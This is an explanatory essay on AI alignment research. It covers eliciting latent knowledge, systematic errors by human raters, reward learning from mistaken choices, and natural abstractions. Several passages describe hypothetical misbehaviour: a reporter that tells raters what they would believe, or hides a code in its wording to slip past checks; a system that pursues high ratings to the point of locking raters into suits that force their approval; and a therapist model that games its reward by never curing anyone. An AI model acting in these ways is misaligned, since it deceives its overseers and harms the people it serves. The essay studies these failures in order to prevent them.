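Developers could also reward *consistency*. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, except that a fake screen in front of the camera later rips in one of them. A human simulator reports a theft only where the rip reveals it, and someone comparing the two reports might notice the inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to produce stories that pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. They suspect that some false story would always pass, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that producing such stories would be easier than translating honestly, and they call this counterexample "very far from watertight".

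In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the institute behind the report, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* counts 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards for 56 of them. Sam Marks won a prize for a version of the consistency idea. He imagined a thief who puts up the fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on, until the tenth attempt happens between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe. Training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump like this when the predictor's state has barely changed. But a predictor might store facts as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state, even though the new sentence can describe a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would then have to jump too.

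Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for giving answers that depend on the predictor's internal state. Two worlds can produce the same video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both because it uses only what people can see, while a direct translator gives different answers. But a reporter could also earn the reward by using the internal state to choose at random among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state but have nothing to do with whether the diamond is there.

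To rule out dice-rolling, others proposed rewarding only answers that help a second AI system reconstruct the predictor's state. A reporter could get round this by hiding a code in its choice of words. If the developer standardised the wording, the reporter could hide the code in false answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to the better versions of this idea, acknowledging that defeating them required an additional pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter could send such a code.

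Entrants also tried limiting how much of the predictor a reporter may read. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, whereas a human simulator also needs the later computation of whether any clue turns up. The order is reversed if a careful thief disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever know. The human simulator can then answer sooner, because disabling the camera ensures that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it is settled whether the thief will take it.

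Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor. Nobody has measured whether this is true of a real system, and it could easily be false for a chatbot that learned its concepts from human writing. The counterexamples give good reason not to treat any of the remedies as a guarantee, but they are weak evidence about which reporter ordinary training would produce.

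### Is the choice really between two reporters?

The human simulator is only one of the reporters that could go wrong. A reporter might learn to reason about the video without reading the rest of the predictor's state or modelling what a person would say. Similarly, a chatbot could learn a rule of thumb, such as "common painkillers are fine at the dose on the packet", which might be right in every case that untrained raters can check. Using this rule involves no attempt to please the raters, but it would still allow the ibuprofen answer.

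This makes the problem broader, because a developer who searches the reporter for a model of human psychology and finds none still hasn't shown that the reporter is honest. It also means that good fit doesn't favour the human simulator in particular. In the example with 10,000 labels, a rule accurate about everything except those 100 interactions would also match every label. If the labels have no mistakes, working out the answer may be simpler than working out what a person would think it is.

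A reporter could also read the predictor's state and still misinterpret it. When people translate between two languages, speakers of either one can object to a mistake. Here only the human teacher gives feedback, so training favours any mapping from phrases to the predictor's variables that makes the teacher's answers come out true. The phrase "the diamond is in the room" could be mapped to the variable for "the camera shows a diamond", which matches every training case. With a larger predictor, training might find stranger matches. Each of the reporter's answers would be true under its own mapping, but the owner would still lose the diamond.

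If this is right, a reporter has to attach the owner's words to the right parts of the predictor's state, not just depend on that state. One suggestion is to train reporters on the judgements of researchers who study the insides of neural networks, so that the reporters learn to interpret parts of the predictor as an expert would. Training would then depend on the predictor's internal structure, but the reporters could also copy any systematic mistakes the experts make.

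Critics have also disputed the assumption that training finds the highest-scoring rule. Training strengthens the computations already in the network that led to rewarded answers. In the medicine example, a network that already tends to answer from its own knowledge of drugs would be rewarded for 99% of its answers. Those rewards might strengthen the tendency so much that the network never develops a model of the raters, even though answers based on such a model would score slightly better.

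This is a good objection to any claim that training *must* produce the human simulator. The 100 mistakes push training towards copying the raters, but whether the network ends up copying them depends on where it starts and what it learns first. Training loss still isn't evidence of which one it learned, because a developer who sees a loss of zero on perfect labels can't tell whether the network became a translator or a simulator.

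### What researchers have found since 2025

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned much of the 2021 argument into theorems. They consider "robustly capable" systems, which always choose whatever earns the most reward on average, even when conditions change. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system *may* still end up simulating the evaluator, provided the training method doesn't favour some robustly capable systems over others.

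The results depend on their conditions more than the title suggests. A real network that keeps giving correct answers about the 100 drug interactions misses some reward, so it isn't robustly capable in this sense and the theorem about mistakes doesn't apply to it. The result for perfect feedback doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system or happen to favour honest systems. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the problem of a contrived dictionary. They illustrate the result with a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the model could learn to predict either whether code works or whether the engineer would think it works, and these predictions would differ only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

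An experiment in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests that a model's own beliefs affect what it learns from a label. The experiment trained a model to say, in a follow-up reply, whether its previous answer was true. The researchers picked very hard exam questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer, and took this as a sign that the model believed that answer. When one version of the training data taught the model to affirm the correct answer and disown its usual mistake, its honesty mostly failed to carry over to new situations. With the other version, which taught it to affirm the mistake and reject the correct answer, the model regained much of that honesty.

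So training on factually false labels produced more honesty than training on true ones, because the false labels matched the model's apparent beliefs. This result is hard to explain if training only fits a rule to the labels, and it gives some support to the critics who say the network's existing computations matter. But the researchers could build this data only because they had the correct answers and could see which wrong answer the model favored. The vault's owner can't check whether the diamond is there and has no independent way to find out what the predictor represents.

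Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a remedy that they connect to ELK. They tell the model during training how good its evaluator is, and afterwards tell it that the evaluator is excellent. In their experiment, a small model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, and was rewarded partly for agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. When they told the trained model that the evaluator could not be swayed, its false-positive rate (wrong answers it called correct) averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same rewards. In three of the nine training runs, the model did not lose its original tendency to agree with the user.

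The task was easier than the vault in one important way, because some of the training rewarded correct answers over agreement. For the least easily swayed evaluators in training, agreeing with a wrong sum earned 0.5 points and rejecting it earned 1. In the vault, no evaluator can reward the truth about undetectable tampering. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea in 2022 and objected that a model might learn how each evaluator in the training data behaves, then behave badly when told about one that never appeared there. Harris and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept, and the results don't rule out that objection for questions that no evaluator can answer.

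*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) is a theoretical study of what a developer can conclude from good behaviour on known cases when a system pursues a proxy for its intended goal. If the developer assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to the goal, that behaviour implies nothing about what the system will do in new conditions. With some assumption about the relationship, the developer can at least narrow the range of what it might do, in sufficiently simple settings.

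*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard theory of learning from examples to learning from many proxies, and examines how many a system has to satisfy in training before it is likely to satisfy others it hasn't seen. Any guarantee depends on how the whole family of proxies relates to the real goal. For example, a developer could collect labels from nurses, patients and general practitioners, and find that a model trained on labels from some of these groups also satisfies the rest. But if all three groups overlook the same drug interaction, the model could satisfy them all and still recommend the ibuprofen.

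## Random and systematic error in human judgements

A man asks a chatbot what might help with his constant tiredness, and it recommends a large daily dose of vitamin B6. Very large doses can damage the nerves in the hands and feet, but usually only after months of use. The chatbot's developer asks 100 raters whether the answer is safe.

Suppose the raters all know about the nerve damage but are working quickly, and each has a 30% chance of marking the answer safe by mistake. If one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the errors are *random*, and the raters who get it right can outvote those who don't. With eleven raters, the chance that most of them get it wrong is about 8%. With 100, the chance that at least half do is about 1 in 45,000.

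Now suppose none of the raters has heard of the nerve damage, because they all think of vitamins as harmless. They all mark the answer safe. This error is systematic, and a vote can't correct it because nobody votes the other way.

Collecting more labels then reinforces the mistake. A learner could estimate the probability of "safe" with Laplace's rule, (safe labels + 1) ÷ (all labels + 2). If every rater answers "safe", the estimate is 2/3 after one rater, about 99% after 100, and 99.99% after 10,000. This predicts the next rater's label very well, but if the learner takes it as the probability that the vitamins are safe, every new label makes it more confident of something false.

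A developer who chose raters by how often they agree would pick the uninformed ones, who know nothing about vitamin B6, over the hurried ones. Two hurried raters agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while two uninformed raters always agree.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Systematic error is the subject of item 20 on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", which sets out why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Tyre and Wentworth (2023) quote the item in full and argue about what it implies in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*.

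Yudkowsky claims that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so predicting their ratings as accurately as possible requires predicting the errors too. The best prediction for the vitamin answer is "safe", and a better learning algorithm wouldn't change that, because the raters would still call it safe. So a system that learns perfectly from human feedback learns a false description of what people want. Yudkowsky concludes that if the system then perfectly maximises the ratings people would give, it will kill them.

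A reader of the dialogue gives an example of such an error. He expects that most people, if asked how much they would spend to save one child from leukaemia, would say that no sum is too large. A system that followed this answer literally would spend the whole health budget on the first child who fell ill.

Tyre doubts that errors like this have to be lethal. A reward model might be wrong in some places, and people would lose something there, but he doesn't see why they would die. Wentworth agrees that a reward model can safely be slightly wrong everywhere. He thinks the danger comes from cases where people's ratings are wildly wrong. In one of his everyday examples, queues take up 95% of his day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it, so he remembers a better day than he had. This is a good example of a predictable error, but the stakes are so low that it is weak evidence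 that such errors could kill anyone.

Wentworth also points out that Yudkowsky's item describes what would happen if a system maximised human ratings, but doesn't show that training on human ratings would produce such a system.

### Neural networks and noisy labels

A common reply is that neural networks cope very well with bad labels. Networks trained to recognise handwritten digits still performed well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, so it seems odd that a few mistakes about vitamins should do more damage.

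But the networks succeed because the noise is spread out. If a picture of a 1 has one correct label and twenty noisy labels divided evenly among the ten digits, "1" gets three labels and every other digit gets two. A network that learns the most common label for pictures like this one will get it right, as long as the correct label has at least a small lead.

A systematic error can make a wrong label more common than the correct one. Many Germans write a 1 with a long upstroke, and an American might mistake it for a 7. If Americans label all the pictures and always make this mistake, the most common label for a German 1 will be "7", and a network that fits the labels well will learn to classify it as a 7. The labels might be 99% correct overall, far better than in the experiments with noise, but the network would still misclassify German 1s.

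The reply has some force when a systematic error is hard to learn. If raters go wrong only in a few cases that have little in common, a network might never learn the pattern, and might instead classify those cases like the correctly labelled ones they resemble. Yudkowsky leaves out this possibility by assuming perfect learning, which real training doesn't achieve. But "vitamins are harmless" is a simple rule that a network able to learn pharmacology should learn easily.

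### Two worlds with the same labels

In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how much can be learned from a limited number of labels when some of the feedback is misleading. Gaikwad imagines two worlds that differ only on a fraction α of questions. Suppose these questions are about supplements, and raters choose between recommending a vitamin and suggesting a blood test. In one world the vitamin is harmless and recommending it is better, while in the other it damages nerves and the blood test is better. On these questions the raters lean one way by ε, so if ε is 0.1, they split 60 to 40.

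A learner with n labels doesn't know which world it is in. Gaikwad shows that in at least one of them, it will do worse than the best possible policy by at least

(γ ÷ 4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

Here γ is the loss from acting as if in the wrong world, and κ measures how much one label about supplements helps to tell the worlds apart. If supplements come up in 1% of questions and ε is 0.1, κ is about 0.081. With 1,000 labels the loss is at least 11% of γ, but with 10,000 this lower bound falls below 0.01% of γ. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of labels grows, as we would expect with random error.

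The paper's remedy is an oracle that flags the questions on which feedback is misleading. The learner can then take a majority vote on just those questions. In this example, about 230 labels on flagged questions would reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ, although the learner would have to search about 23,000 questions to find them.

However, the paper's definitions describe a harder problem than the one its proof solves. They have raters favour the better answer 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other. If the vitamin is harmless, 60% choose the vitamin. If it is harmful, 40% choose the blood test, so 60% still choose the vitamin. Because the split is the same in both worlds, the learner can't work out which world it is in, however many labels it gets. The proof instead assumes that most raters choose the vitamin when it is harmless and the blood test when it is harmful,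 so they are noisy but right on average. Under the definitions as written, the oracle wouldn't be enough, because the learner would also need to know which way the raters are wrong.

### Would a model act on its raters' mistakes?

A model could learn to predict that raters will approve of the vitamin and still not recommend it. Wentworth expects a capable system to form something like the human concept of happiness even without labels. But he thinks training on ratings would make it pursue high ratings instead, because that earns more reward whenever ratings and happiness conflict. The human simulator likewise earns more reward than the direct translator when some labels are wrong.

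Tyre answers that early in training, before a model has a detailed picture of its raters, it could already be learning simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, and that these lessons might last. Tyre adds that raters would heavily penalise a system that, in a simulation, locked people into suits that forced them to press the approval button. Wentworth replies that a system that understood its training well could avoid doing this only because the real raters, watching the simulation, would disapprove. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to lock up the real raters, who would then be forced to approve of everything. The system would only need to predict accurately how each action would affect its ratings, without a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

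The disagreement is about how far a system generalises from its training. If it learns too narrowly, Tyre says, it might refuse to stab someone with a pine-handled knife but agree to use a birch-handled one. It has to learn a general rule against violating people's bodies from such examples. But if it generalises further, it might treat every example as evidence of what raters reward, and the rule would no longer protect anyone.

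Wentworth thinks a very general system would rely mainly on explicit models and planning, which would make it more likely to generalise this far. Tyre partly accepts this but has limited trust in arguments about what such systems must be like. He suspects that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, worked more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. The dialogue gives a plausible account of how a system could come to pursue ratings, but it contains no experiment showing how often training has that result.

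They agree that omniscient raters would remove the pressure to prefer ratings over happiness, although the ratings would then fit both aims equally well.

### Inferring values from mistaken choices

Developers could also try to work out the values behind people's choices and correct for their mistakes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone values from what they do. Early methods assumed that people choose the best option, either always or with some random error. Other methods assume particular limits on how people think. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues) models people as planning a little, acting and then planning again. A program with this model can recognise a person's goal even when their plan is failing.

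Christiano asks whether this could work for human values in general. To make the task as easy as he can, he assumes unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and he considers even this problem wide open.

More accurate prediction doesn't remove human error, because a perfect model of a person would reproduce their mistakes. To do better than the person, a system has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of error "the main affair". He doubts that people are rational agents with some noise added, and thinks that describing all the ways they fall short of rationality would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. He does think the approach can work in narrow domains such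 as driving from one place to another, where the aim is obvious and the errors are fairly simple, unlike in designing a city.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot determine what a person values from her actions alone. They divide the person into a *reward function*, which represents her values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all her mistakes. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the actions observed.

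Suppose a rater prefers that a chatbot tell a drunk man to take a taxi rather than drive home slowly, and that it tell a tired man to take vitamin B6 rather than get a blood test. At least three explanations could account for both choices.

| What she values | What mistakes she makes | Drunk man | Tired man |
|---|---|---|---|
| People staying healthy | Overlooks slow-acting harm | Taxi | Vitamin |
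| Avoiding sudden injuries, but not slow ones | None | Taxi | Vitamin |
| People coming to harm | Overlooks slow-acting harm, and always picks the option she thinks is worst for her aims | Taxi | Vitamin |

A chatbot that tried to keep people healthy on her behalf would warn the man about nerve damage. If it thought she wanted people to come to harm, it would look for something more dangerous than vitamins.

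Further observation can rule out some accounts. If the rater switches to the blood test after learning about the nerve damage, she evidently did care about slow injuries. But the same switch fits the account on which she wants people to come to harm and chooses against her own aims, because she now knows that the vitamin is dangerous. An observer could also say that she never makes mistakes, and values the vitamin answer while she is uninformed and the blood test once she is informed. The theorem applies even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

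When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the rater with reversed values needs little more than two extra minus signs, one for her values and one for her planner. A program for the account in which everything she does is exactly what she wanted doesn't have to describe her mistakes, so it is probably shorter than a program for the true account. These claims are less rigorous than the theorem because program length depends on the programming language, and the claims fail in some contrived languages.

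Yet people infer one another's values every day, and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about values or rationality that behaviour alone can't establish. For example, we make such an assumption when we treat the rater's considered judgement as a correction of her first judgement rather than as a new preference. A language model might learn these assumptions from human writing. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that a developer who relies on them is relying on more than the rater's choices.

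### Mistaking means for ends

A system can also misread people who have all their facts right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes the taste and chose them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

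They describe a three-state environment to show how serious this confusion can be. We can illustrate it with a version of another of their examples, an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. The therapist asks patients to resist washing for a minute, and is supposed to build up to longer periods. Suppose a day spent waiting for a patient is worth 0. A day on the one-minute exercise is unpleasant and worth −1, but it can lead to a cure the next day, which is worth 100. After a cure, the therapist goes back to waiting, with a 1% chance each day that a new patient arrives.

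A therapist that always moves on to the cure spends about 98% of its days waiting and earns an average reward of 0.97 a day. Suppose the raters approve of the exercise because they expect it to lead to a cure, and the reward model scores it at 2 instead of −1. Moving on to the cure then earns an average score of 1.00 a day, but repeating the one-minute exercise with the same patient forever earns 2. The therapist that maximises this score never cures anyone, and its true average reward is −1 a day, the lowest possible in this environment.

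Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of this kind produces the same failure if the final goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. They also show that the confusion arises because the standard method of learning rewards from comparisons assumes that raters judge only what has happened so far, whereas people also consider what it will lead to. If raters compare single steps this way, the method learns how promising each state is and treats that as its reward, even with unlimited data. The raters may be completely right, so fixing the error requires a better account of what their choices mean rather than better raters or more of them.

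The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever valuable outcomes are hard to repeat and the unrewarding steps towards them are easy to repeat, but they haven't proved this. They cite an experiment in which an AI system played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. It had to get past a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

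### When a developer knows what raters believe

Raters' judgements also depend on what they think the AI system can do. A rater might want a perfect driver to take a short road along a cliff, but a clumsy driver to take a longer road away from it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that changing human raters' beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

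Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a rater's mistaken belief can reduce the trained system's reward. If a rater misjudges the worth of one action in one situation by δ, the system's total reward falls by at most δ ÷ (1 − d), where d is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much future rewards count. If d is 0.9, an error of 1 lowers the total reward by at most 10. The proof assumes that the rater's choices contain no noise and that the system follows all of them. The paper concludes that raters should have beliefs that suit what the system will be able to do after training, and generally shouldn't imagine a perfect system.

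If developers knew what raters believed, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and Forré work out when this correction would reveal the raters' values, and one of their examples involves a person reviewing code. Suppose she values working code at 1 and a security vulnerability at −10. She scores one piece of code 1 because it works and she misses its vulnerability. A learner that already knows from other code that she values working code at 1, and assumes she saw the vulnerability, will conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

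A learner with information about what she missed can avoid this conclusion, but it still can't determine how much she minds vulnerabilities. If she hasn't noticed any in the code she scored, her scores don't depend on them, and the learner could even infer that she likes them. It needs one more piece of working code with a vulnerability she does notice. She scores this 1 − 10 = −9, so the learner can work out the −10 and correct her score for the earlier code from 1 to −9 without her reviewing it again.

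In general, the learner can recover the reviewer's values if every combination of features that could really occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believed she saw. Raters who had never heard of the danger from vitamin B6 could therefore still teach a system that the answer was unsafe, but only if they had marked down other answers in which they could see the nerve damage. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Lang and Forré assume that the learner already knows how the reviewer gets from her values to her scores.

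The learner needs a list of every feature the reviewer cares about, how strongly each is present in every case, and how strongly she believes it is present. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has such a list. They prove that a broader model of beliefs can serve the same purpose if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own, and they suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, and they haven't tested the proposal. Even if it worked for vitamin B6, where a pharmacist could tell the developer what the raters had missed, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge would return for a harm that nobody has discovered.

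## Whether the concept is easier to learn than the proxy

The labels themselves don't favour the concept of safety over the raters' idea of it. But a language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text, including pharmacology textbooks and reports of people who took the wrong medicines. Researchers call this stage pretraining, and the later training on human judgements fine-tuning. If a model has already learned in pretraining which drugs injure the kidneys, fine-tuning may only have to get the model to use a concept it has already learned. Wentworth made this more hopeful argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020), three years before defending the pessimistic view of raters' mistakes against Tyre.

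### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's main example is a tree. A computer simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest could predict everything the trees will do, but no part of it would stand for a tree. To count the trees, someone would have to specify which clusters of molecules make up a tree, and that would be enormously complicated. Wentworth calls this specification the *embedding* of trees in the model. Many neural networks that learn only to predict have a much simpler embedding, in which a single neuron, or a pattern across a few neurons, becomes active when a tree appears.

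He explains the difference by what a predictor can leave out. The exact position of each molecule in an oak has some effect on a person across the field, but the motion of the air between them obscures it. The oak's presence does have a predictable effect, for instance on where the shade falls. A *natural abstraction* is a summary that keeps only the information that matters far away, and that doesn't depend much on what exactly counts as far away. The simulation tracks everything, so it doesn't need such summaries. Real networks have limited capacity, and the *natural abstraction hypothesis* predicts that many different learners will arrive at the same summaries.

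One reader of the essay contrasts "tree" with the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part". People and image-recognition networks both seem to have the first concept but not the second, although people can form the second if they try.

A simulation of every molecule in humanity would contain human values somewhere, but a developer would have to find them before training a system to follow them. If a network had a simple embedding of human values, a small change could make its decisions depend on them. In 2020 Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems that learn by prediction would have such an embedding.

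### Alignment by default and its window

Suppose pretraining has given a model a simple concept of harm, and developers then fine-tune it on human labels. Wentworth suggests that bad labels might help the model learn to use that concept. If the labels are noisy enough, they fit both the concept of harm and a detailed model of the labelling process, including its raters, instructions and mistakes. The model already has the concept but would have to learn the details of the process, so reusing the concept may be easier.

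This works only if the labels are good enough for the system to learn the concept but too poor for it to learn the labelling process. Wentworth warns that there may be no labels that meet both conditions.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what the window depends on. Suppose fine-tuning picks the rule with the shortest total description, counting the rule and the labels it fails to predict. (Real training favours simple rules only loosely.) If the model has about a million concepts, pointing to one takes 20 bits, or 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Modelling the raters takes another 1,000 bits. Suppose also that the raters make a systematic mistake on 1% of answers, and that random slips affect 1% of all labels.

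With so few slips, each label carries up to 0.92 bits of information, so 22 well-chosen labels could identify the concept. On each answer where the raters are systematically wrong, relying on the concept instead of a model of the raters costs an average of

(0.99 − 0.01) × log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 6.5 bits

After 154 such answers, or about 15,400 labels, the added length exceeds 1,000 bits, and modelling the raters gives the shorter description. Labels of different quality give different windows.

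| Random slips | Systematic mistakes | Labels needed to identify the concept | Labels at which modelling the raters pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 22 | 15,400 |
| 30% | 1 in 100 | 170 | 205,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 154,000 |

Random slips widen the window because they hide the pattern in the raters' systematic mistakes. Making those mistakes rarer also widens it, without making the concept harder to identify.

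Wentworth expects most of the standards people train on to fall outside the window, because even a little data would be enough to distinguish them from what people want. Developers might still find one inside it by trying many standards and keeping the systems that seem to behave well, but this would also select systems that merely look good to them. He gave this path a 10–20% chance of working if values do have a simple embedding. Multiplying by the 70% chance that they do gives 7–14%, and he estimated the overall chance at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

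### "What people call safe" is a concept too

A reader objected that a good predictor will learn a concept of what is safe and also several concepts of what people *say* is safe, with different versions for groups such as doctors, worried parents and a company's safety team. Labels record what people say, so these concepts will tend to fit the labels better than the concept of safety does. The more versions there are, the more likely one of them is to fit best.

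Wentworth agreed and said this problem was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. He said his 10–20% estimate basically came from it.

The objection undermines the assumption in the calculation above that modelling the raters takes an extra 1,000 bits because the network has to learn their habits from scratch. If pretraining has already supplied a concept of what people without medical training call safe, pointing to it takes 20 bits, the same as pointing to safety. The first few systematic mistakes then favour the raters' opinion, and the window almost disappears. Another reader suggested temporarily removing the network's concepts of what people say, so that fine-tuning would have to use the concept of safety itself, but didn't think this was likely to work.

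The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a related difficulty in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). A pattern of activity that seems to a developer to represent human flourishing might instead represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", perhaps in a YouTube video.

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, also doubts that the concept people want is simpler than its rivals. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, but getting caught visibly annoys that person, so he expects a system to learn "don't get caught" first. If he is right, developers couldn't get the intended concept by stopping training before the system learned the details of its raters' reactions. Byrnes has no experiment to support this order of learning, but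 his example shows that the intended concept need not be the simpler one.

A model may still represent the concept of safety even if the labels fit people's opinions better. In the comments on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), one reader compares predicting people with predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. Similarly, a model might predict an untrained rater's verdict on the ibuprofen answer by combining information about the drugs with information about what the rater has never learned. This is a good reason to expect a capable model to *represent* the danger, but not to expect fine-tuning to make the model act on it.

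### What happens as models improve

A more capable model will probably have a better concept of harm, but it will also have a better model of the rater. In the calculation, if a stronger model needs only 100 extra bits to describe the raters instead of 1,000, the window closes after 1,540 labels instead of 15,400. It still needs 22 labels to identify the concept. Greater capability can therefore narrow the window unless developers also use it to help raters make fewer systematic mistakes.

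Pretraining might protect the concept if it favoured true claims over popular errors. Krestnikov (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in the text would give the correct solution 50%.

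When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. Smaller models were no more likely to give the correct solution than a wrong one. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the 86-million-parameter model was correct only 48.8% of the time. In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the choice of wrong answer followed a pattern the model could learn.

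If medical text works the same way, pretraining would help filter out scattered misprints about doses but not a systematic error such as "vitamins are harmless". The evidence is limited because the models were small, the subject was maths, and in one experiment the models favoured the correct answer over a consistent false rule, by 55.6% to 44.4%. Krestnikov also suspected that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, but withdrew that explanation after two experiments failed to support it.

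### Values and the things people value

Wentworth is fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than random collections of atoms. He is much less confident that the values themselves are, since they vary across cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. He later said that almost everyone he had talked to about *Alignment By Default* had missed this distinction. Kidney damage is an input, so different learners may well agree on what it is. How much risk the climber may take with his own life is a question about values, and there may be no natural abstraction that answers it.

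Another reader distinguishes two meanings of "human values". One is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, which the reader doubts anyone could recognise from ten examples. The other is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. A model can learn that from ordinary text whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but the reader calls it a "horrific mess" of contradictions and wouldn't want to live with an AI that maximised it.

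Yudkowsky instead expects an AI system to share human concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, but not concepts that depend on the mind using them. For example, people call something easy to understand when it takes them little effort. An AI system that has nothing like effort might lack this concept or divide things up quite differently. Yudkowsky puts human values among the mind-dependent concepts.

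One reply is that people's behaviour, like their values, depends on what goes on inside them, so a system that predicts people well would benefit from representing what they are trying to achieve. Wentworth accepts that this might be true of many such concepts, but points out that an AI system could use a concept to predict people without using it to make its own decisions.

A concept that works in familiar cases could still fail in new ones. Byrnes argues that when people ask whether a new technology would be good for human flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and consult their own reactions, so their concept automatically keeps up with their values. An AI system without those reactions has only its learned associations, which may conflict in situations unlike any in its training. A commenter replies that people also learn much of their morality from culture and argument, and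 that language models such as Claude already use moral intuitions from their training to reason about fairly unfamiliar cases. Byrnes doesn't consider science-fiction scenarios a real test of this, even if a model answers well, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

### When two minds must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concept must be expressible in another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, called *latents*. Each agent's latent has to account for every connection between the two parts. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

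- **Mediation:** given the latent, neither part carries any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Measuring either region gives the same reading, and after that, learning how the molecules move in one region adds almost no information about the molecules in the other.

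If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must determine it, whichever latent he uses. Any information that the two parts share must be in Bob's latent, and redundancy means that each part contains Alice's latent. The guarantee also requires redundancy, because Bob could use the complete state of either part as his latent. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if each part by itself determines her latent. If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is also approximate.

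A drug's rate of kidney damage and the share of raters who would mark the ibuprofen answer safe could both be natural latents. Large sets of records from two similar hospitals would give nearly the same rate, and two large panels from the same population would give nearly the same share. In each case, once you knew that figure, you could learn little more about one sample from the other. So the theorem can guarantee a translation for the proxy as well as for the concept, and it doesn't imply that training will pick either one. In the climber's case, if mountaineers and parents apply different standards, neither group's labels are enough to work out a common standard, and redundancy fails.

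Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and their examples are physical or statistical rather than moral. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls their result "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express.

### Do different models converge?

If many concepts are natural abstractions, separately trained networks should come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

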